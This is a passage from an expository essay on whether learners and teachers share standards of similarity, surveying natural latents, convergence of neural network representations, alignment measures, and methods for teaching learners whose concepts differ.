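- Mediation: each agent's latent explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Alice can work out her latent from either observable alone, so that Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

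A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The theorem assumes that the agreement condition holds and that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Both X₁ and X₂ contain information about Λ_A. By mediation, whatever the two observables share must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent contains that information too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

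Temperature is the standard example. An observer can learn the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from either of two well-separated portions, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. The theorem also covers real cases, which satisfy its conditions only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand and notes which side came up more often in each. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more frequent side to within about 0.12 bits.

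Natural latents don't always exist, and an exact one exists only if some quantity is the same in both observables and they are independent once its value is known. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. The theorem shows that translation is possible, but it doesn't show that minds will converge. Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal argument for convergence. They argue that because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant, both a predictor with limited capacity and a reasoner that can't rely on any single input have a reason to track it.

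The theorem doesn't settle the dispute about the blocks. Let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of the same block from different angles. Each shows the block's shape, colour and size, and the photographs have nothing else in common. Their natural latent is the combination of all three features. Shape alone doesn't qualify, because it doesn't explain the shared colour. Teacher and learner can both have this latent and still weight the three features differently. If the observables are instead how the block rolls today and how it rolls tomorrow, shape alone may be the natural latent, but whoever chose those observables has already decided that rolling is what matters.

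Two learners' latents can also be translatable into each other without preserving similarity. Bob might represent temperature by code numbers assigned at random, so that 20 and 21 degrees get unrelated codes. His latent and Alice's would still determine each other, but Alice would treat the two temperatures as similar and Bob would not, so they would generalize differently from the same examples.

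### Convergence between neural networks

The third version concerns trained neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and the distances between these lists give a similarity ordering.

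"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized world in which convergence is provable. Their learner has to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. The best it can do is to make the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

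K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If pictures and sentences each correspond one-to-one with the underlying events, a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences will arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, so the proof doesn't cover them. As a partial test, the team derived similarities between colours from how often colours occur together in small photographs, and separately from language models. Both came out roughly like the human arrangement of colours.

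Their main measure of convergence is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n items, the researchers find the k items nearest to it in network A and the k nearest in network B, and count how many appear on both lists:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that the lists are identical for every item. The measure compares only each item's k nearest neighbours. Among 78 image-recognition networks tested on photographs of places, those that performed better on other visual tasks agreed more with each other. Huh and colleagues then compared image networks with language models, giving the image networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the score reached only 0.16. With k = 10 and 1,024 pictures, a picture and its caption therefore shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest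 neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### What the measures compare

Later studies used several measures and seemed to contradict each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain much of the conflict by ranking such measures by strength. The following table shows where the agreement rate for triplets falls in that ranking.

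| Measure | A perfect score requires agreement on | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | which k items are closest to each item | near neighbours |
| Spanning-tree overlap | which links join all items into one network at the least total length | global, but built largely from near neighbours |
| Triplet agreement rate | the order of all other items by their similarity to each item | global |
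| Representational similarity analysis (RSA), rank version | the order of all distances between pairs | global |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | all distances, up to a change of scale | global |

If no two distances are equal, perfect CKA implies a perfect score on every other measure, but the reverse doesn't hold. If one learner's distances are the squares of another's, the two learners answer every triplet alike but have a CKA below 1. So neither a low CKA nor a high neighbour overlap is enough to tell whether two learners would generalize alike.

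### The dispute over the trend

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. The similarity measure CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which rises as the lists of numbers get longer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recomputed the best score many times, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded a threshold that nearly all the shuffled scores fell below.

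They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks, again with 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured agreement with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when they used neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between neighbours or on global structure.

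Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the neighbour result. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours can be quite unlike it, because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. It stayed stable when k grew with the collection. Shi and colleagues point out that keeping k fixed in a larger collection means comparing at a finer scale, which explains at least part of the fall. But pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two image networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 at the same finer scale. Image and language networks therefore do seem to differ in which items they place closest together.

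Koepke and colleagues also tested global structure, using photographs from the ImageNet collection and captions of up to 500 words. Measured by CKA, which mainly reflects broad divisions, agreement between image and language networks was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement among image networks. Measured by RSA, it was only 51 to 58 per cent. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. Within single categories, however, where the details should matter most, RSA agreement was 77 to 85 per cent of the corresponding agreement among image networks. This is higher than for the whole collection and does not fit their conclusion well.

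A defender can argue that global agreement remains if we ignore distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks by their spanning trees and found that agreement generally rose with ability, even after Gröger's correction. The trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match. The paper took these results as evidence that global relations converge while distances do not. However, a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of those that image and language networks shared, so spanning-tree overlap mostly repeats the near-neighbour result.

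Shi and colleagues were equally critical of the evidence against global convergence. Correcting the best score over all layers can reverse a trend, because the chance level of CKA may grow faster than the score. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original sign. Global convergence is therefore an open question, and the best-supported finding is that more capable networks agree more about roughly which items are close to each other.

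Whether the trend will continue is also uncertain. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models with the same image network and found that recent models no longer followed the earlier trend when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Extending the trend predicted the newer models' agreement with the image network less accurately than guessing their average. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

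Shi and colleagues also proved that more data need not remove differences in how learners measure similarity. They studied a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Two copies can reach equally perfect solutions while stretching their internal spaces differently. Under an idealized form of training, the amount of stretching depends on the random starting values, not on the data. A common training penalty on large weights removes the difference, so in this case an engineering choice settles the standard of similarity that the data leave open.

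### Comparing models with people

Convergence among machines helps a human teacher only if the machines converge on something like the human standard. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 language models with triplet questions about 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The researchers used each model's roughly 35,000 answers to build a map of the objects. They compared each map as a whole with one based on 4.7 million human choices, measuring how much of the human arrangement the model's map explained after rotation and rescaling.

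Model size had little influence on how close models came to people, though larger models should have come closer if the world alone drove convergence. The clearest difference was between models that had received extra training in following instructions and those that had not (t = 5.11, p < 0.001). This training may have made the models' similarity judgements more human, since people write or rate much of the material. But it may only have taught the models to answer the question as asked, in which case the other models' maps would have been noisier without reflecting a different standard.

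Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a pressure towards the human standard in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*. They added a layer to each of four image networks and trained it to help a learner pick up thousands of new concepts from a few examples each. They then used more than 4.6 million human choices to test how well the networks predicted which of three photographs people would pick as the odd one out. For all four networks, the probability that the version with the added layer fitted people better than the original was above 0.99. The improvement also appeared when the three photographs came from three different categories and when they came from two. When all three came from the same category, it was clear in three of the four networks.

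The same study included two tasks close to teaching by example. When people learned a hidden category from feedback, such as whether objects belonged in a kitchen, the retrained versions of all four networks predicted their choices better. When people learned what earned a reward, only two of the four improved. The researchers used no human similarity judgements in training, but they took the concepts from CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text. When they took them from an earlier layer of CLIP, which responds more to textures and parts of objects, the results were less like human judgements in nearly every test. Having to learn quickly seems to make networks group things more as humans do only if what they learn already resembles human concepts.

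### From convergence to safe teaching

Suppose the learner in the block example has converged much of the way towards the teacher. The teacher now gives shape a weight of 10, colour 8 and size 1, and the learner gives shape 8, colour 10 and size 1. They agree on 136 of the 168 triplets, or 81 per cent, up from 62 per cent. For both of them, each object's nearest neighbour is the one that differs only in size, so their neighbour overlap for k = 1 is a perfect 1. Yet if A is a "yes" and B a "no", they still disagree about D, E, F and G, as before. The teacher's slight preference for shape and the learner's slight preference for colour are enough to give them opposite answers on all four.

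These weights are contrived, and a concept whose members are very different from everything else could still be taught despite such a difference. But the example shows that even a high general score doesn't guarantee that a lesson will work. The score also depends on which items are compared. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that the similarity of two representations depends on the data fed to the models as well as on the models. If the comparison includes only A, B, C and H, shape and colour always vary together, so teacher and learner assign identical distances to every pair and all five measures in the table give a perfect score.

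*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance can't settle what a representation is about, a form of this problem that philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, its pattern of occurrence doesn't determine whether it represents horses or the wider category "horse or cow on a dark night". Lewis would choose the more natural candidate, but the learner's behaviour on the next dark night will depend on its own dispositions.

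Defenders can reply that teaching doesn't need identical orderings. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the candidate meanings before they hear the word. If the world gives every capable learner the same candidates, a few labels may be enough to pick one out. This is a good reply when the rivals are as strange as grue, but it helps less with shape and colour, because both are good candidates and the first two labels fit both.

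A goal may also depend on different groupings from those that help with prediction. In Huh and colleagues' idealized world, similarity measures how often things occur together. Smoke and fire would count as very similar, which is useful for predicting one from the other. A learner that had seen several demonstrations of putting out a fire might then fan the smoke away and count the room as safe. Two suitcases of the same make are alike for almost every physical prediction, but a traveller who says "bring me my bag" wants only one of them.

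The reply is that knowing who owns the suitcase also helps predict who will claim it and who will complain. A learner that predicts people well has to represent whatever people care about, so capable learners should have the concepts that human goals require. This seems right, but a learner can have a concept without using it to generalize from a demonstration. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents with translatable concepts still have to work out which words refer to which concepts. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, and expect that special-purpose systems may find their own shortcuts.

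### World or shared data

Networks may also agree because they learned from similar material. Image networks train largely on photographs that people chose to take, and language models on texts that people chose to write. Both therefore reflect human judgements about what is worth recording, even if their training collections have no items in common. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement about categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

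The design of the networks can also produce agreement. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random starting values had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained models had only 0.612. By this global measure, training seems to have made the models less alike. Gröger and colleagues found that unrelated representations can have a high CKA, so part of either figure may be chance agreement. Still, researchers can't attribute all the agreement between trained networks to the world unless they compare them with untrained networks of the same design.

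Defenders of this view can point to agreement between networks trained on different collections of photographs. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers joined part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on photographs of places. The combination worked well with only a simple conversion between the parts. People selected both collections, however, so the experiment doesn't rule out a common human source for the agreement. Huh and colleagues also suggest that pictures and text can agree only as far as they carry the same information, and they found that fuller captions increased agreement. Koepke and colleagues confirmed the increase but found that it levelled off after 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement among networks of the same kind.

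Learners encounter the world only through data, so an experiment has to separate the effect of the world from the effect of people's choices about what to record. One group of networks could learn from records that nobody had chosen or described, such as footage from cameras fixed at random places and readings from unattended sensors. Each network would get records from different places, with no text and no overlap. If the world supplies the standard, these networks should agree more with each other, and with people's answers to triplets, as their predictions improve. If shared data supplies it, agreement should depend on how much data the networks have in common, so it should stay low in this group however well they predict.

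A second group of networks could learn from texts and pictures that people had selected in the usual way but edited to follow false regularities, such as colour determining what rolls. Networks trained on different samples of this material would presumably agree with each other. If they grouped blocks by colour, their agreement would have come from the data, because colour doesn't determine what rolls in the real world. Both experiments would need untrained networks for comparison. They would also need triplets from within categories as well as between them, because every account already predicts agreement on broad categories.

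## The view that a teacher can adapt to a learner who sees things differently

A lesson can succeed even if teacher and learner have neither inherited the same standard of similarity nor acquired one through experience of the world, as long as the teacher allows for the difference. A teacher who knows that the learner attends to colour can choose examples in which colour is no help. On this view, a mismatch does harm only when teachers don't know about it and choose the examples that would have worked on themselves.

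### Two more labels

In the eight-object example, the teacher gives shape a weight of 3 and the learner gives colour a weight of 3. With A (round, red, large) labelled "yes" and B (square, blue, small) labelled "no", they disagree about four of the other six objects. Suppose the teacher works out why and labels E (round, blue, small) "yes". This also corrects the learner about D, which differs from E only in size. They still disagree about two of the five unlabelled objects, F and G, which are both square and red. The teacher then labels F "no". G differs from F only in size, so the learner rejects it too, and the two no longer disagree about any object.

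| Object | Shape, colour, size | Teacher | Learner, given A and B | Learner, given A, B and E | Learner, given A, B, E and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | round, red, small | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D | round, blue, large | yes | no | yes | yes |
| E | round, blue, small | yes | no | labelled | labelled |
| F | square, red, large | no | yes | yes | labelled |
| G | square, red, small | no | yes | yes | no |
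| H | square, blue, large | no | no | no | no |

The learner's labels now match the teacher's, but it still gives colour three times as much weight as shape, and its agreement rate with the teacher is still 62 per cent. If the teacher introduces a new word the next day and again labels only A and B, the learner will again sort by colour. Well-chosen examples correct one concept at a time, and correcting this one required labels for half of all the objects.

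Labelling only A "yes" and F "no", which differ only in shape, would have worked from the start. This works whatever positive weights the learner gives colour, size and shape, so the teacher doesn't need to know the weights. But the teacher does need to know which features the learner uses. Suppose a learner instead describes blocks by colour, size and whether they are "matched", meaning round and red or square and blue. For this learner, A and F differ only in whether they are matched, so it will accept B, C and H and reject D, E and G, getting four of the six wrong.

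### Scrambled grids

Experimenters can create a mismatch between teacher and student and measure how much teaching suffers when the teacher ignores it. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) does this with a task called GRADE. Teacher and student see the same items on a square grid, where the categories fill either the quarters or the columns. The experimenters swap items between positions, so neighbours on the teacher's grid may be far apart on the student's. The further the swaps move items, the lower the alignment score. The teacher knows every item's category and reveals one item from each category, chosen from the middle of that category on the teacher's own grid. The student has to classify the remaining items.

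In simulations with nearest-neighbour students, higher alignment between teacher and student always helped unless the teacher made very many errors. Some students did better with an error-prone teacher whose grid resembled theirs than with an accurate teacher with a dissimilar grid.

The team then had simulated teachers teach 480 people, using grids of blank cells or of stick-figure dinosaurs. A faultless teacher with an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same student accuracy as a teacher with an error rate of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.8. However, all the teachers in the experiment were faultless, and the researchers simulated errors afterwards by changing some of the correct answers at random and marking the students' work again. A teacher who really held those mistaken beliefs would also have chosen some examples badly, as the error-prone teachers in the simulations did. The comparison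 therefore expresses how much misalignment reduced these students' accuracy, but it doesn't show how well they would have learned from an error-prone teacher.

People also didn't always behave like nearest-neighbour learners. When the categories were columns, participants often used other strategies, and several filled in the grid with a tiling pattern. For blank cells in columns, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59, which was not statistically significant with six levels of alignment (p = 0.221). For dinosaurs in columns, it was 0.86 (p = 0.027).

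These teachers chose examples using their own grids. In further simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues let some teachers adapt to their students. An adaptive teacher tried 100 random sets of examples on a model of each student and kept the set with the best average result. With a single student, such a teacher is equivalent to one whose grid completely matches the student's. As the class grew, average accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off, because one set of examples had to serve students with different grids. The adaptive teachers started with a correct model of every student, so the simulation shows how much such a model helps but not how a teacher could get one.

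Schools could instead try to pair students with teachers who already see things as they do. One set of simulations assigned 1,000 students to 30 teachers based on both alignment and error rate. Students averaged 39 per cent accuracy, the same as when everyone went to the most accurate teacher, though the most successful tenth did slightly better with matching, at 61 per cent against 57. Random assignment gave an average of 33 per cent and the best possible assignment 49 per cent. Matching students well requires a good estimate of how each will do with each teacher, and alignment scores apparently provided only a rough one.

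### When the teacher's picture of the learner is wrong

A teacher who adapts relies on a model of the learner, and some errors in that model are much more harmful than others. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) analyzed the effects of such errors for a learner that gives every candidate rule h a starting score Q₀(h). Each example that contradicts a rule multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. The learner then picks a rule with probability proportional to its score. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error below a target ε.

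Suppose first that the teacher misjudges the starting scores, but each estimate lies between (1 − δ₁) and (1 + δ₂) times the true score. The learner's error will then be at most

ε(1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If every estimate is within 20 per cent, this is 1.5 times the target, a mild penalty. But the theorem does not cover an important kind of mismatch, in which the learner gives a rule a score of zero because it would never think of that rule. Any positive estimate of that score is wrong by more than any finite factor. The theorem applies to a teacher who knows which rules the learner considers and is slightly wrong about how plausible the learner finds them.

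Misjudging the learning rate, η, can make a lesson fail. A teacher who thinks η is 0.9 expects one counterexample to remove 90 per cent of a wrong rule's score. If η is really 0.1, the rule keeps 90 per cent of its score, and the teacher stops long before the learner is ready. Devidze and colleagues prove that a misjudgement of any size can, in the worst case, leave the learner wrong at least half the time. In their tests, lessons failed mainly because the teacher misjudged when to stop, and they suggest that the teacher check the learner's progress during the lesson.

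### Teaching a learner whose features are unknown

Computer programs that teach people can check progress with quizzes, as schoolteachers do. The program in *Becoming the Expert* (2015) shows the learner an image, asks which class it belongs to, and then reveals the correct class. It can't directly observe the learner's judgements about all the images, so it estimates them from the learner's answers.

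In a simple case, the teacher can learn everything they need from a few answers. Suppose a learner scores blocks using one weight each for shape, colour and size, adding the weights for round, red and large and subtracting them for square, blue and small. It gives the large round red block a score of 5, the large round blue one −1, and the small round red one 3. Changing a feature changes the score by twice its weight. Changing red to blue lowers the score by 6, so colour has a weight of 3. Changing large to small lowers it by 2, so size has a weight of 1. The three weights add up to 5, so shape also has a weight of 1.

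Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, use this idea for a teacher and learner who describe cases by different features. The teacher represents a case as a list of numbers x, the learner represents it as G(x), and the teacher doesn't know G. The learner's answer is a weighted sum ⟨w, G(x)⟩. If G is linear, there is a list of weights v in the teacher's own terms such that

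⟨v, x⟩ = ⟨w, G(x)⟩

for every case. With d features, the teacher can find v from the learner's answers to d suitably different questions. The teacher then treats v as a "virtual learner" and picks the examples that will move it fastest towards the right weights, without ever finding out what the learner's own features are.

This method works only if the learner uses a weighted sum and the teacher knows its learning procedure. If the learner answers only "yes" or "no" instead of giving a score, the teacher can only approximate v and must also know the overall size of the learner's weights. The learner's description of a case must also depend only on things the teacher can describe. If the learner's answers depend on a scratch the teacher can't see on the underside of a block, no v will reproduce them.

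Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, assume much less. Let X be a finite set of cases, H the set of rules the learner might adopt and h* the rule the teacher wants to convey. A teaching set is a collection of labelled cases consistent with h* and with no other rule in H. Let t be the size of the smallest such set. A teacher who knows H can present a teaching set of that size, but Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues study what a teacher can do without knowing H.

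If the teacher can't interact with the learner, the answer is very little. Dasgupta and colleagues construct an example with k features and 2k cases. The target rule is "all features are positive". The learner looks at only one feature, and accepts a case if that feature exceeds some threshold, but the teacher doesn't know which feature it is. With four features, the positive cases are

(1, 2, 3, 4), (2, 1, 3, 4), (2, 3, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 1)

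and the negative cases are the same lists with minus signs. A learner that looks at the third feature needs only two examples, (2, 3, 1, 4) and its negative, because these are the cases closest to the boundary at zero. If the teacher leaves out (2, 3, 1, 4), every positive example has at least a 3 in third place. The learner can then set its threshold at 1.5 and will reject the missing case. The same happens with each of the other features, so a teacher who doesn't know the feature has to label all eight cases. With 100 features, two examples would be enough for a teacher who knew the right one, and a teacher who didn't would need 200.

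Interaction changes this. In each round, the teacher gives some examples, the learner adopts a rule that fits all the examples so far, and the teacher tests the rule on every case in X. The teacher keeps a weight for each case, all equal at first, and repeatedly doubles the weights of the cases the learner got wrong until they add up to at least 1. Each case also has a randomly chosen threshold. When its weight passes the threshold, the teacher presents it as an example. Cases that the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the likeliest to become examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner reaches the target within t log₂(2|X|) rounds, and the expected number of examples is at most

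(1 + t log₂(2|X|)) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For a million cases, a million possible rules, t = 10 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 3,900 examples. The teacher never learns what features the learner uses and needs only an upper limit on the number of rules.

In a test with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the method found 4,445 examples that brought a learning program within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with all 60,000.

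The method can require a lot of testing. In the example with a million cases, up to 209 rounds of testing on every case would take some 200 million questions, and Dasgupta and colleagues say that the method suits machines better than people. They also show that a teacher who wants certainty has to ask about every case or else teach it, because the learner may be choosing between the target rule and another that differs from it on a single case. If the supply of cases is unlimited, the teacher can work with a random sample, but the resulting guarantee, like that of a held-out test, covers only new cases from the same source.

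The guarantee also assumes that h* is one of the learner's possible rules, which may be false when teacher and learner have different concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention the well-known finding that young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one think the tall glass contains more. If such a child can represent the level of juice in a glass but not its volume, no selection of cases will single out an adult's rule for what counts as a fair share. The child first has to acquire the concept of volume.

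### Goals demonstrated by someone with a simplified picture

When a teacher demonstrates a goal, the learner can do some of the adapting. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) criticises the standard way of inferring goals from behaviour, using the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bicycle lane. The pedestrian may not have noticed the lane, but an observer who assumes that everyone sees the whole street as it is would have to conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

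That method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, such that someone who wanted to collect as much reward as possible would have behaved as the demonstrator did. If ζ is the observed behaviour, the observer calculates

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

and works out P(ζ | R) on the assumption that the demonstrator planned with the true dynamics T, that is, with correct beliefs about where each action leads. Rane and colleagues replace this with a joint inference about the reward and the demonstrator's simplified picture of the task, T̃, which they call a construal:

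P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

They also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by leaving out the construal. If v is the total reward that a policy can expect to earn in the real task, then

|v(joint) − v(reward only)| ≤ [γ |R|max / (1 − γ)²] × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay, and |R|max is the largest possible reward. The last term, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures the largest difference between the true and simplified pictures of an action's result. The limit grows quickly as future rewards count for more, since γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99.

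Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, but it is informative only for small mismatches. Any policy's total reward lies between −|R|max/(1 − γ) and |R|max/(1 − γ), so two policies can never differ by more than 2|R|max/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, this simpler limit is stricter than the bound once the mismatch exceeds about 0.22. A demonstrator who mistakes a passable door for a wall has a mismatch of 2, well above that threshold.

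Their own test case involves this mistake. Demonstrators walk through a maze towards a pink or a yellow goal. Blocks of dark blue squares stand in the way, but some blocks contain a light blue notch that people can walk through. Some demonstrators don't notice the notches and treat every block as solid. In the hardest case, the demonstrator prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches, so they go to pink in the one maze of three where they can reach it without a notch, and settle for yellow in the other two. A program that infers only the reward is confident, wrongly, that the demonstrator prefers yellow. The joint program correctly infers that the demonstrator prefers pink and doesn't use notches, since this explains all three routes.

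The correct answer depends on the maze in which both goals were accessible. If the program had seen only the other two mazes, a demonstrator who preferred yellow would have behaved the same as one who preferred pink and ignored the notches. Joint inference removes a false assumption but adds rival explanations, so the observer may need more varied demonstrations to decide between them.

To find out whether people reason in this way, the team showed the same routes to 100 participants and asked what each demonstrator preferred and whether the demonstrator had realized that notches were passable. In the hardest case, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint program's (0.970) than with the reward-only program's (0.757), though these figures rest on only four scenarios. The instructions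 had told participants that some people overlook the notches, so the study shows only that most people can allow for someone else's simplified picture after a hint. The program needed more than a hint, and the researchers built the possible construal into it. They acknowledge that this would be inadequate in real settings, where a demonstrator might overlook any of countless features.

### Showing and telling

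A teacher who suspects that examples will mislead the learner could explain the rule in words. This works well if teacher and learner perceive the same things. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested what happens when they don't. Learners had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles added points, squares subtracted points and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle or square added or subtracted. All teachers saw the value of every object, but only half also saw the shapes and colours that the learner saw. After each round, the teacher either sent the learner written messages or played the same round while the learner watched.

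| Who played | Average score over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Player alone, seeing the values | 168 |
| Learner taught by demonstration, teacher not seeing shapes and colours | 105 |
| Learner taught by messages, teacher seeing shapes and colours | 100 |
| Learner taught by demonstration, teacher seeing shapes and colours | 98 |
| Learner taught by messages, teacher not seeing shapes and colours | 59 |
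| Player alone, seeing only shapes and colours | 59 |

When teachers couldn't see the shapes and colours, their written messages helped learners no more, on average, than having no teacher. They couldn't write "pink circles are best", so they wrote about positions and particular objects, which helped little in the next round. Teachers who demonstrated mostly played as well as they could. They didn't need to know what the learner saw, because the learner could watch which objects the teacher collected and look for a pattern in the features visible to the learner.

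Words had an advantage over demonstrations when the teacher saw what the learner saw. The most valuable objects were circles of one particular colour, pink for half of the players. Only learners whose teachers could see shapes and colours and write about them learned how important this combination was. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to learn the simpler idea that circles are good. When a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner can't tell from that alone whether its colour, its shape or both made it worth collecting, but a teacher who writes a message can explain this.

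The study put language at a greater disadvantage than ordinary teaching would, because messages went only one way. A learner who could reply "I see pink circles and blue squares" might have removed that disadvantage in the first round. The study shows that explanation depends heavily on knowing how the learner perceives things, and that demonstration depends on it less, at least for simple goals.

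### Teaching the ordering first

Every method so far leaves the learner's similarity ordering unchanged and works around it. An alternative is to correct the ordering before teaching anything else. In the eight-object example, the learner could do this by asking the teacher one question, which two of A, E and F are most alike. A and E differ in colour and size, and A and F differ only in shape. The teacher picks A and E, which shows that shape counts for more than colour and size together. A learner that adjusts its weights to fit this answer will sort all eight objects correctly from the original two labels, and won't have to adjust the weights again for the next word. This assumes that the learner and the teacher describe the objects by the same three features, and that the teacher judges similarity with the coming lesson in mind.

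Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, applied the idea to robots, which may have to carry a mug near the table for one person and well away from a laptop for another. Their program shows a person three movements of a robot arm and asks which two are most similar. Each answer provides two triplets. If the person pairs a with b, then a is more like b than like c, and b is more like a than like c. The program represents each movement ξ as a list of numbers φ(ξ), and measures the distance d between two movements as the squared distance between their lists. It then adjusts φ to reduce the following penalty for each triplet:

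max(d(a, b) − d(a, c) + α, 0)

The penalty is zero when a is nearer to b than to c by at least the margin α. The program learns what a particular person wants only afterwards, by using that person's choices between two movements to fit a reward function to φ(ξ).

In simulations, the researchers knew the four features that mattered, such as the distance from the laptop. After 1,000 similarity questions, the program's representation predicted these features better, and led to better predictions of preferences, than representations learned from preferences alone or without human answers. With only 100 questions in the more complex environment, where each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, the program's representation did no better than chance or the other methods. A random representation often did better than one trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a program trained on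 preferences can learn features that merely happen to correlate with what people want, and that a new preference is harder to learn from such features than from random ones.

Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. The resulting representation was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features in that experiment. It also improved the predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025), including those of people whose similarity answers the program hadn't used (p = 0.043). The gain was much smaller than in the simulations. Some participants found the three-dimensional movements hard to judge on a flat screen, or struggled when the two features pulled in opposite directions. The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered and, in their own words, almost "engineered" the participants' representation. The study doesn't show whether the questions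 would reveal features the researchers hadn't thought of.

Copying the teacher's ordering does not always help, either. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026), researchers scored four robot-control systems and an image-recognition network on how far situations with similar representations call for similar movements. They then trained each system to match the network's representation. The two systems that had scored lower than the network became more successful at their tasks, and the two that had scored higher became less successful. Four systems are too few to establish a rule, but copying the teacher can evidently harm a learner whose own standard already suits the task better. This matters less when the teacher wants to convey a personal preference or the meaning of a word, because the teacher's standard then helps to determine the right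 answer.

### Knowing the learner and asking the learner

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes most of the problem is already solved. To choose examples that suit a particular learner, a teacher has to know how that learner will generalize from them. In GRADE, the researchers gave the adaptive teachers correct models of their students.

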